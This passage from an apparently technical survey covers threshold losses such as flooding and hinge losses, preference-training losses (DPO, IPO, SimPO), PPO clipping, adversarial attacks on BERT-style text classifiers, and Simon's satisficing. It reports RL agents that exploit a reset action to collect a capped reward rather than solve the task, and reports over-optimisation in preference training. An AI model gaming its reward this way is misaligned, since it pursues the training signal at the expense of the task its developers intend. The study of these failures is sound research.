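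Flooding can also make test accuracy vary more between training runs. Xie and colleagues trained ten models per method on CIFAR-10 and found that the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.16 percentage points with ordinary training, 0.29 with flooding and 0.19 with iFlood. On CIFAR-100, accuracy varied less with iFlood than with ordinary training. Flooding fixes only the average loss, so different runs can distribute that loss across the examples in different ways.

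### Larger gains in test loss

Threshold losses affect the test loss more than accuracy. Holland and Nakatani trained networks for 500 epochs with no weight decay and measured the difference between the average test loss and the average training loss. The table compares these differences with the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability.

| Data | Ordinary | Flooding | SAM | SoftAD | Equal probabilities |
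|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.60 | 3.11 | 3.67 | 2.70 | 4.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 |

Since the training loss can't be negative, the test loss is at least as large as the test loss minus the training loss. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ordinary models therefore had a higher test loss than a model that gives every class equal probability. They classified many images correctly, but gave the correct class so little probability in some of their mistakes that a few very large losses dominated the average.

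Keeping the training loss higher reduces this difference even if the test loss stays the same, but only slightly. The levels chosen for flooding and SoftAD averaged between 0.01 and 0.22, while the difference fell by about 2 on CIFAR-10 and by more than 4 on CIFAR-100. Most of the reduction must therefore come from a lower test loss.

SoftAD had the lowest test loss and the smallest weight norm on all four data sets. All four methods had similar accuracy, though SAM was slightly ahead and used twice the gradient computation. So SoftAD improved the predicted probabilities much more than the predicted classes.

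Dividing a trained model's scores by a constant chosen on validation data can also correct overconfidence. This changes the probabilities but not the predicted classes, and it requires no retraining. To show that a threshold loss is worth using for its probabilities, an experiment should compare a model trained with that loss to an ordinary model whose scores are rescaled this way.

A threshold can also make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, Bae and colleagues found that iFlood was badly calibrated when the model's confidence was above about 0.7. iFlood holds the probability of every training label near e^(−b), where b is the flood level, so training does little to make the model more confident on easy images than on hard ones. AdaFlood, which sets lower flood levels for easy images, was better calibrated than ordinary training.

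Flooding can also improve one measure while worsening another outside image classification. Bae and colleagues trained models to predict the time of the next event in a sequence, such as an Uber pick-up. With one type of network, flooding cut the typical error in the predicted time (the root mean squared error) from 75.8 to 64.3, but raised the loss on new data, based on the probability of the actual time, from 3.86 to 4.01. AdaFlood improved both, to 59.7 and 3.75. With a transformer, flooding improved both measures slightly, and AdaFlood cut the error from 71.0 to 54.9. These gains are much larger than those on images, but they again come from only three runs. In its preference experiments, Feasible Learning lowered the highest test loss but raised the average.

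### Noisy labels in larger data sets

The theory predicts that stopping helps most when labels are noisy, and experiments with per-example thresholds support this. Xie and colleagues replaced 10% to 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. iFlood gave much better predictions on new examples than flooding or ordinary training, and its lead grew with the noise. Bae and colleagues also found that iFlood did better than ordinary training on both data sets. AdaFlood did better still when the noise exceeded about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on SST-2.

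It is less clear why a single threshold for every example works so well here. For data in which a share α of the labels is wrong, Xie and colleagues derive a flood level of −log(1 − α), or 0.22 for 20% noise. At this level, iFlood's target probability for each training label is 0.8, which minimises an upper bound on the loss of a model that takes the noise into account. But the target applies to wrong labels too, so a network that meets it everywhere has still learned to predict them, only with less confidence. iFlood may help because it stops pushing on the many correctly labelled examples, or because training ends before the network has fitted all the wrong labels. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures.

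### Resistance to adversarial text

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input to alter the model's prediction. For text, the changes should leave the meaning intact, for example by replacing a word with a synonym. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed flooding as a defence when fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, for classification, on the idea that a less overconfident model is harder to attack successfully.

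Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested this defence and several others against two attacks: TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and TextBugger, which can also misspell them. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, first on the original sentences and then under each attack.

| Model | Training | Original | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
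| | Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% |
| | Flooding-X | 95.0% | 5.4% | 29.7% |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary | 95.2% | 8.6% | 39.7% |
| | Flooding-X | 95.2% | 7.4% | 31.7% |

Across four data sets and both attacks, Flooding-X improved BERT's accuracy under attack in all eight comparisons, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points. It helped the newer RoBERTa in only two of eight and DeBERTa in three of eight. These results agree with the direction of the original finding for BERT, but the improvement doesn't extend reliably to similar models. Even for BERT, the TextFooler attack still reduces accuracy on SST-2 from about 90% to 12%.

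Wang and Lin suggest that flooding stops the model from learning fine distinctions it needs under attack, and that it treats all examples alike instead of targeting the vulnerable ones. They don't test this explanation separately. Flooding may be more useful as an addition to adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs, because it can limit how far the model memorises those inputs. Flooding-X took only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 4 to 10 times for the slowest form of adversarial training.

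Both attacks can also overestimate robustness. They try out changes and keep those that make the model less sure of its prediction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that this search can fail if the model's confidence hardly varies, whether it stays close to 1 or close to an equal split between the classes. The model then looks robust, although the changes that would fool it still exist. If the scores are so far apart that the probability rounds to exactly 1, a search that uses only probabilities can't tell which changes help.

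This illusion could distort a test of flooding in either direction. A very high flood level could push the model's confidence towards an equal split and make it look stronger than it is. A low flood level leaves the model's confidence less extreme than ordinary training does, so the attack may search more effectively against the flooded model and make the ordinary one look better by comparison. A fair test would rescale both models' scores to similar confidence before attacking them.

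The same caution applies to the best defence in the benchmark, which divides the scores during training by a number that depends on the model's uncertainty. It raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 6.6% to 43.3%. A simpler version that always divides by 10 reached 41.6%. A model trained this way tends to learn larger scores to compensate for the division, so part of the gain could be illusory if the attack uses the undivided scores.

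### Small models and old data sets

Most of this evidence comes from models and data sets that are small by current standards. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009 and has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Xie and colleagues included ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Flooding changed accuracy on ImageNet from 77.24% to 77.25%, and iFlood raised it to 77.58%. They also tested both methods on a model that predicts which adverts people click, using Criteo, a set of about 45 million advertising records. The chance that the model ranks a clicked advert above an unclicked one rose from 78.1% to 78.4% with flooding and to 79.1% with iFlood.

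The largest model in the adversarial benchmark has 567 million weights. Wang and Lin also tried Llama 3, with 8 billion, but left it out of the attacks because it classified the original texts less accurately than the smaller models did. The Feasible Learning experiments also included a model with 8 billion weights, but used it to test bounds on each example's loss instead of flooding.

Results from small image networks may not carry over to large language models. An image network may train on the same 50,000 pictures hundreds of times, until its training loss is almost zero. A language model usually trains on most of its pre-training text only once or a few times. Its training loss therefore stays well above zero and would never reach a low flood level, so flooding would have no effect.

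Fine-tuning is a more likely use, because it often repeats a small data set. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three to five epochs, flooding raised accuracy by 0.74 points at identifying duplicate questions and by 0.64 at matching questions to answers, but lowered it by 0.02 on film reviews. iFlood raised accuracy by 0.82, 0.85 and 0.21 points on the same tasks.

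## Using a threshold when training on preferences and rewards

After teaching a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. Once the model favours the preferred answer by a large enough margin, a loss can keep increasing the margin, stop changing it or reduce it, as in classification. Reinforcement learning trains on rewards instead of pairs, and its thresholds limit different quantities.

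### From pairs of answers to a margin

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. It then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a fixed reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

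A language model gives each answer a log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). In this section, the gap is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The gain, Δ, is the model's gap minus the reference model's gap, so it is zero when training starts. The DPO loss on a pair is

log(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

This is the logistic loss with a margin of βΔ, so it never goes flat.

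*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treats two other methods as different losses on the same margin. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, and IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model. Its margin m is β times the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, and its loss is log(1 + e^(γ − m)), where γ is a target margin.

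The table gives the slope of each loss at four values of the margin x, which is βΔ for the first three methods and m for SimPO. The last three methods have a target of 1.

| Method | Loss | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−x)) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.002 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | −2 | 0 | +2 | +10 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | log(1 + e^(1 − x)) | −0.73 | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.007 |

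Published versions of these losses differ. Many papers write the IPO loss as (Δ − 1/(2β))², which halves the target. The original method in *SLiC-HF* (2023) applies the hinge to the gap without subtracting the reference model's gap. It also adds a cross-entropy term that raises the probability of a chosen answer, to keep the model close to its starting point. Because of that term, the full SLiC loss continues to change the model after the hinge term reaches zero.

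### SimPO's target moves the push

SimPO's gradient has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(m − γ)), multiplied by β, where m is the margin and γ is the target. The weight is 0.5, half its maximum, when the margin equals the target, and about 0.007 when the margin is 5 units above it. SimPO therefore keeps pushing the margin up after it reaches the target, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the push as lasting only until then.

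SimPO's target γ only shifts the logistic curve to the right. If the one-weight model from the first section were trained with this loss, its weight would grow roughly as γ + log t instead of log t. Late in training, the target therefore adds a constant to the margin but doesn't limit the margin's growth.

Meng and colleagues found that values of γ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well. They tested the target separately on two versions of Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, using AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate, corrected for answer length, from 21.5% to 16.8% on one version and from 32.1% to 30.9% on the other. Using total instead of average log-probabilities lowered it much more, to 11.9% and 19.1%, so most of SimPO's advantage comes from averaging over tokens.

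As the target γ rose, the model ranked more of the held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate first rose and then fell, and the preferred answers became less likely.

### What each loss does when people disagree

The argument for IPO starts with pairs on which all annotators agree. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer the first of two answers, and training can fit this pair freely. The table gives the gain that minimises the expected loss at β = 0.1.

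| Share p | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100% | no finite value | 10 | 10 or more |

DPO's best gain is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which grows without limit as p approaches 1. If only one person labels each pair, every pair looks unanimous. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO may then converge to a model that always gives the same answer, and that IPO's inventors designed it to avoid this. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that DPO's implied reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL penalty, whereas IPO optimises bounded preferences. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO overfitted in a small synthetic test and IPO did not.

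Label smoothing also gives DPO a finite target. The smoothed version, cDPO, assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, and its gradient reverses once the model's predicted probability of the stated preference exceeds 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that happens at a gain of 22.

### A target that can be negative

All the losses based on Δ measure progress from the reference model, which may rank the answers the wrong way round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make this explicit by treating DPO as a softened hinge. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

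max(0, reference gap − model's gap).

The target is therefore the reference model's gap, which is negative if the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Suppose the reference gap is −10, and training raises the model's gap to −4. The gain is 6, so at β = 1 the DPO loss is only about 0.002. But the rejected answer is still about 55 times as likely as the preferred one under the trained model.

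Yang and colleagues argue that weak gradients can trap a model in this region. The problem is worse when β is larger. In this example, the gradient weight at a gap of zero is 0.00005 with β = 1 but 0.27 with β = 0.1. DPO's gradient never reaches zero, so in principle it can still correct the ranking.

A loss that stops completely at its target can leave the ranking permanently wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero IPO loss leaves the rejected answer ahead whenever the preferred answer trails it in the reference model by a log-probability gap larger than the target gain. With a reference gap of −10 and a target gain of 5, training ends at a gap of −5, where the rejected answer is still about 150 times as likely.

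One remedy that Yang and colleagues propose raises the target only where necessary. They choose a minimum gap and add to each pair's target a smooth approximation of any shortfall between the reference gap and that minimum. With a minimum of 1, a reference gap of −10 gives a target of about 1, while a reference gap of 5 leaves the target at about 5. The loss is still logistic, so it keeps pushing the gap wider after the target is reached.

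They tested a related method in which a pair's target depends on how likely the reference model considers the two answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. Its 90% interval overlaps SimPO's.

### Adaptive targets that disagree

Two other methods adjust the training signal for each pair according to how much better the preferred answer seems, but in opposite directions. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a larger target margin for pairs with a clear winner and a smaller one for close pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) strengthens the training signal on close pairs and weakens it on clear ones.

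They disagree about what a close pair means. Sun and colleagues treat it as a sign that the label may be wrong, so the model should learn less from it. Rho treats it as a subtle preference that the model hasn't yet learned, whereas an obvious one can make the model overconfident. AdaFlood and class-wise flooding differ in much the same way in how they treat hard examples. To measure closeness, Sun and colleagues use the language model's own margin, which changes during training, while Rho first trains a separate reward model.

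Sun and colleagues found an average gain of 4.4% over other methods across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With Qwen 2.5, for example, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0%. Rho tested a 7-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and found a lead of about 5 percentage points over the strongest competing method. Because the tasks and competing methods differ, these results don't show which rule is better.

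Neither method makes the loss go flat. Sun and colleagues move the target inside a logistic loss, as SimPO does. They show that their loss approximates label smoothing for small changes in the target, but unlike true label smoothing, it has no finite best margin. Rho multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a fixed weight. For a pair with a single label, this changes how strongly training pushes the margin up but doesn't make it stop.

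### What limits DPO in practice

Real DPO runs do stop at a finite gain, because training ends or the gradient becomes too small to matter. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this with a tolerance τ, the gradient size below which updates become negligible. The value of τ depends on the noise in the gradients, the learning-rate schedule and the length of training. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the gain has size β/(1 + e^(βΔ)). Setting this equal to τ gives

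Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

The formula applies only if β is greater than 2τ. Below that, the slope is already under the tolerance at the start, and training hardly changes the model. The gain is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. With τ = 0.0006, a β of 0.001 is too small to have much effect, and the gain is largest at a β of about 0.0028. The predicted gain is 59% of this maximum at β = 0.01 and 11% at β = 0.1.

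This contradicts the usual advice that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent on small batches. The final KL divergence was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest values of β the model barely changed. The pattern fits the formula, although he estimated τ from the same runs. AdamW partly hides the effect because it rescales the gradients.

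The DPO loss is also a poor measure of how far a model has moved, because it depends only on the product βΔ. A loss of 0.31 on a pair corresponds to a gain Δ of 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01.

Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same minimum but without the extra factor of β in the gradient. As β approaches zero, this loss becomes a straight line, like the unhinged loss.

### Why limiting the gap does not limit either probability

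The gap between two log-probabilities depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 1%, and the target is to widen the gap by log 4, or about 1.39. The model can meet this target by giving the answers 2% and 0.5%, or 0.02% and 0.005%. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, nearly all of the two answers' original probability has moved to answers outside the comparison. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same point about IPO and DPO, which control the ratio between two answers but not how far each probability moves from the reference.

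Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible answers. The data contain two conflicting labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The trained model can therefore reach the lowest loss by splitting all its probability evenly between them, or by giving almost all of it to the third answer, which never appears in the data.

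They observed a similar shift in a small experiment with a recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. The training data contained one preference between two sequences of actions. With each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and the network gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data.

A model can improve even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues trained language models, win rates rose at first as the probability of the preferred answers fell, and dropped only after it fell further. The cross-entropy term in the original SLiC loss counters this decline because it acts on an answer's own probability. The KL penalty in RLHF compares whole distributions of answers, but bounding the DPO loss on each pair, as Feasible Learning does, still constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

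### Which loss over-optimises least

Over-optimisation means that a model keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse. Rafailov and colleagues compared over-optimisation in DPO, SLiC and IPO by training Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. They then used GPT-4 to judge each model's summaries against those in the data set.

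Models trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimised, with win rates that rose as the models moved away from the reference model and then fell. With weak constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO over-optimised less and usually had a lower KL divergence at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline in win rate.

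In this test, the flat region of the hinge gave no visible advantage over the logistic loss, possibly because each run used every pair only once. The flat region could then prevent updates only on pairs where the model already exceeded the target after training on other pairs. On those same pairs, IPO reduces the margin. Part of IPO's lower KL divergence also follows from its formula, since at the same β it starts reducing the margin at a gain where DPO is still increasing it.

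None of the training statistics reliably indicated quality. Neither the final loss nor the share of pairs a model ranked correctly was strongly related to its win rate, so a model reaching a margin target is weak evidence that its answers are good.

Reducing over-optimisation also doesn't guarantee a better model once each method has well-chosen settings. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The first four rows come from Meng and colleagues, who tuned every method, and the last row comes from Yang and colleagues.

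| Starting model | SLiC | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 10.9% | 11.8% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 24.1% | 20.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 12.3% | 14.4% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.9% | 35.6% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct (Yang) | 15.1% | 20.4% | 25.1% | 25.9% |

In every row of the table, DPO beats IPO by 3 to 7 points and also beats SLiC. The order can change with the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, IPO beat DPO by 17.8% to 15.9% when training started from the base Llama 3 model. The methods also differ in more than their thresholds, so the table doesn't show the separate effect of stopping or pulling back. IPO seems most useful when a developer can't tune β or tell when to stop.

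### Clipping in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that did better than expected more likely. For a language model, an action is usually the choice of the next token. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, a widely used method with a threshold on how far each update should change the policy.

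Let r be the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. PPO maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function replaces any r outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the interval.

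If A is positive, the expression rises with r until r reaches 1 + ε and is flat beyond that. If A is negative, it is flat once r has fallen below 1 − ε. The gradient disappears only on the side that the advantage favours. If a good action has somehow become less likely, PPO still pushes its probability up, however low r is. Written as a loss for a good action, the objective is

A max(0, 1 + ε − r)

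plus a constant, which is a hinge with its threshold at 1 + ε.

In absolute terms, this threshold moves each round. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that each round collects new data with the current policy and measures r against that policy. The ratio therefore resets to 1, and PPO can push in the same direction again.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action that starts with a probability of 1% reaches the threshold in every round. Its probability is 1.2% after one round, 6.2% after ten and 95% after 25. The clip slows the change without limiting the total. Even within a round, r can pass the threshold, because momentum and training on other actions still change the weights.

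The push eventually slows because the advantage shrinks as the action becomes the policy's usual choice. In RLHF, the KL penalty can also limit how far the policy moves, because the penalty's reference model stays fixed while PPO's reference point moves.

### A capped reward that still displaced the task

Designers can also limit the reward itself. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether capping the total reward keeps agents from exploiting it. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earns between 0.1 and 1 for succeeding, with more for finishing sooner.

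Metoyer added a second reward based on three numbers, called needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, and the matching event reduces it. Let D be the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's extra reward at step t is the fall in D:

D(t) − D(t + 1).

Over an episode, the intermediate values of D cancel, so the total reward is the starting D minus the final D. Since D can't be negative, no behaviour can earn more than 0.75. An agent that repeatedly relieves a need gets a reward each time but loses it as the need grows back.

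In some runs, the agent also had an action that set all three needs to zero at once. PPO solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, it succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The capped reward helped agents when they had no reset action. With growth of 1/160 per step and PPO's usual rescaling of advantages within each batch, agents with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the capped reward raised this to 20 of 20, and adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1 of 20.

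### Why the optimum was not to blame

An agent that never reaches the goal earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. At the same growth rate, an agent that resets its needs once and reaches the goal about 17 steps later earns about 1.7 before discounting (counting later rewards for slightly less). Metoyer computed discounted returns for 200 layouts of each task and found that, with the reset action available, the best route that solved the task always returned at least 1.46. The best strategy therefore used the reset once or twice and still solved the task.

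The trained agents returned only 0.69 to 0.72, less than half as much. They chose almost randomly among the seven actions and hadn't learned to press the reset action either. At the slower growth rate, they pressed it on only 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that a nearly random policy already collects almost all of the capped reward. An agent choosing at random would take the reset action about 91 times in a full episode, which would keep the needs low throughout. The agent would then have little more to gain from that reward, while its small, frequent amounts would mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this explanation. Of the 80 runs, 79 reached the goal at least once, usually early. Of those, 77 later failed, and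 only seven of the 77 had partly learned the task first. The cap limited how much reward an agent could get in an episode, but it didn't ensure that PPO would learn the better strategy.

The comparison of returns covers only the sampled layouts and assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, whereas the PPO agents saw a 7-by-7 area. Metoyer also used one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. A different bonus for random exploration might change the result, since the failed policies stayed close to random.

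### How a small cost restored the task

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each press of the reset action. The last column of the table gives the total penalty the agent would receive for 91 random presses.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing | Cost of 91 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 9.1 |
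| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 91 |

Before the experiment, Metoyer predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at a cost of 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best strategy stops using the reset at a cost of about 0.011, which is between the cost that failed and the first cost that worked.

The size of the total penalty may also help explain the jump. At 0.01 per press, the penalty for acting randomly is about equal to the maximum capped reward. At 0.1, it is twelve times that maximum, so changing a nearly random policy can raise the total reward substantially. Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, which would show how abrupt the change is. At 0.1, the agents also learned more slowly than agents without the reset action, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still pressed it at least once per episode on average.

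## Judging whether the objective is satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon objected to the standard picture of a rational chooser who compares all the options and takes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people do such calculations in complex situations. He proposed simpler procedures that people could carry out, and in 1956 he called this behaviour satisficing.

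### Simon's account

Simon's main simplification is to classify every outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon calls this threshold the aspiration level.

Simon anticipates the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One reply is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to answer the $16,000 offer without knowing whether a better one will come. Another is that the extra money may matter so little to the seller that classing offers only as acceptable or unacceptable is a good approximation. Simon does allow some preference among acceptable offers, since the seller in his appendix takes the highest when several arrive on the same day.

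Satisficing saves effort because the search can end early. In linear programming, a feasible plan is one that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, and finding one is a different task from finding the best one. Simon points out that requiring a minimum pay-off only adds one more inequality to the list. Once a plan satisfies them all, there is no need to check for a better one. He tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. There are about 10^24 variations of sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he had to examine fewer than 100 for each position.

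The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so a search that keeps failing can eventually succeed under a lower standard.

### Four tests for a training objective

Simon's account suggests four questions to ask about a threshold loss:

- Does the objective give the same value to every model that meets the standard, like Simon's two-valued pay-off?
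- Does training stop changing the model once it meets the standard?
- Does the standard apply to what the developer cares about? The house seller's standard is a price, which is what the seller wants. A training loss only stands in for good performance on new cases.
- Does the trained model itself settle for good enough? Simon's seller both holds the standard and makes the choice. In machine learning, the standard belongs to the training procedure, while the trained model makes the later choices.

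| Objective | Same value for all models that meet the standard? | Does training stop there? | Is the standard on what matters? | Does the trained model satisfice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, no weight decay | Yes | Yes, if some model meets every threshold | No, training margins have no fixed scale | The loss doesn't settle this |
| Hinge with weight decay | No, smaller weights are better | No, it continues to the best balance | Partly, it favours a large normalised margin | The loss doesn't settle this |
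| Flooding | No, a lower loss is penalised | No, the weights keep moving | Partly, label noise gives the level a meaning | The loss doesn't settle this |
| Squared loss and capped scores | No, each example has a best score or gap | Only at the exact target or a compromise | No, the target is a chosen score | The loss doesn't settle this |
| Feasibility constraints | Yes | Eventually, if some model meets every bound | Partly, each bound is a probability on a training example | The loss doesn't settle this |

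Without weight decay, the hinge loss is close to Simon's idea, because the loss is zero and plain gradient descent stops once a model meets every threshold. The loss does have more than two values, since below the threshold a margin of 0.9 gives a smaller loss than a margin of −2. Gradient descent depends on that slope to improve the model, but the slope doesn't affect the comparison between acceptable models. The difference matters more when no model can meet every threshold. Simon's chooser would then lower the aspiration level, whereas training with the hinge loss keeps the threshold fixed and minimises the total shortfall, which is ordinary optimisation.

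Weight decay ranks the acceptable models by the size of their weights. With weak decay on separable data, the objective amounts to maximising the normalised margin, despite its threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry describes a view, common in economics, that people with limited time and information are still maximisers once all their constraints are clear. Hinge loss with weight decay fits that view better than Simon's.

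Flooding sets a target rather than a minimum standard. With a flood level of 0.05, a model with a training loss of 0.06 gets a better flooded loss than one with a training loss of 0.01. A seller who judged offers this way, with a target of $15,000, would prefer $16,000 to $25,000. Training also continues after the loss reaches the flood level.

One reasonable defence of this penalty is that a lower training loss isn't a better outcome if the model achieves it by memorising wrong labels, whereas $25,000 is better for the seller. Holding the training loss up may therefore help a developer meet a standard for performance on new data. Flooding could then be a means of satisficing, but the flooded objective is still to hit a target.

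The squared loss and label smoothing also have a target, and a model that can't reach it on every example ends at a compromise. A cap on the benefit of a low loss would instead go flat, like the hinge. If L is an example's loss, max(L, 0.05) equals 0.05 whenever L is below 0.05.

Feasible Learning applies Simon's feasibility test almost directly, since it treats every model that meets the bounds as equally good. Training may still go further than the bounds require before it stops. If no model can meet the bounds, the version with slack relaxes them, much as Simon's aspiration level falls after a failed search.

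### Whether the standard is on the right thing

All these standards apply to training examples. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) find that the machine learning literature has largely ignored satisficing. They would apply the standard to a model's effects instead, and argue that a model for a public institution needs to do better than the institution's current practice, whatever its loss. Their example is a system meant to reduce the number of people in jail before trial. Its evaluators compared it with the rule that court services already used to set priorities, and found that the system led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. A model could meet that standard after training with any loss, including one that never goes flat.

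Developers can also maximise another quantity through their choice of threshold. When Ishida and colleagues searched for a flood level, they trained each model towards a fixed training loss, but chose the level that maximised validation accuracy.

Simon's house seller can do the same. If the seller knows the probabilities of all future offers, they can maximise the expected sale price by setting each day's acceptance price to the amount they can expect to get by waiting. The seller then takes the first offer above that day's price, but the price itself comes from a full optimisation. Simon concludes that it is important to say which level of a decision one is describing. He thinks most sellers lack the information to calculate these prices, and would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

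### What decides among acceptable models

If an objective gives all acceptable models the same value, the model that training produces depends on the optimiser, the step size and the starting weights. Simon noticed a similar problem in chess, where a player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another. Which mate the player will find is hard to predict because no theory gives the order of the search.

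Suppose a linear model is trained to recognise photographs of insects, and every insect in the training set is sitting on leaves. In each insect photograph, a feature for the insect's shape is 1 and a feature for leaves is 3. In every other photograph, the values are −1 and −3. With weights a and b on the two features, every training example has a margin of a + 3b. Starting from zero, gradient flow on the hinge loss ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, so the leaf feature contributes nine tenths of the margin. A new photograph of an insect on bare ground, with a leaf value of −3, has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model misclassifies it.

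The weights (1, 0) also have zero hinge loss, and they classify the new photograph correctly. Gradient descent relied on the leaves only because that feature had larger values. The logistic loss would lead to the same direction here, so the problem can occur without a flat region. Ramirez and colleagues point out that ordinary training also doesn't distinguish between models that fit the data perfectly. But a threshold loss accepts many more models, including ones that fit the data less closely.

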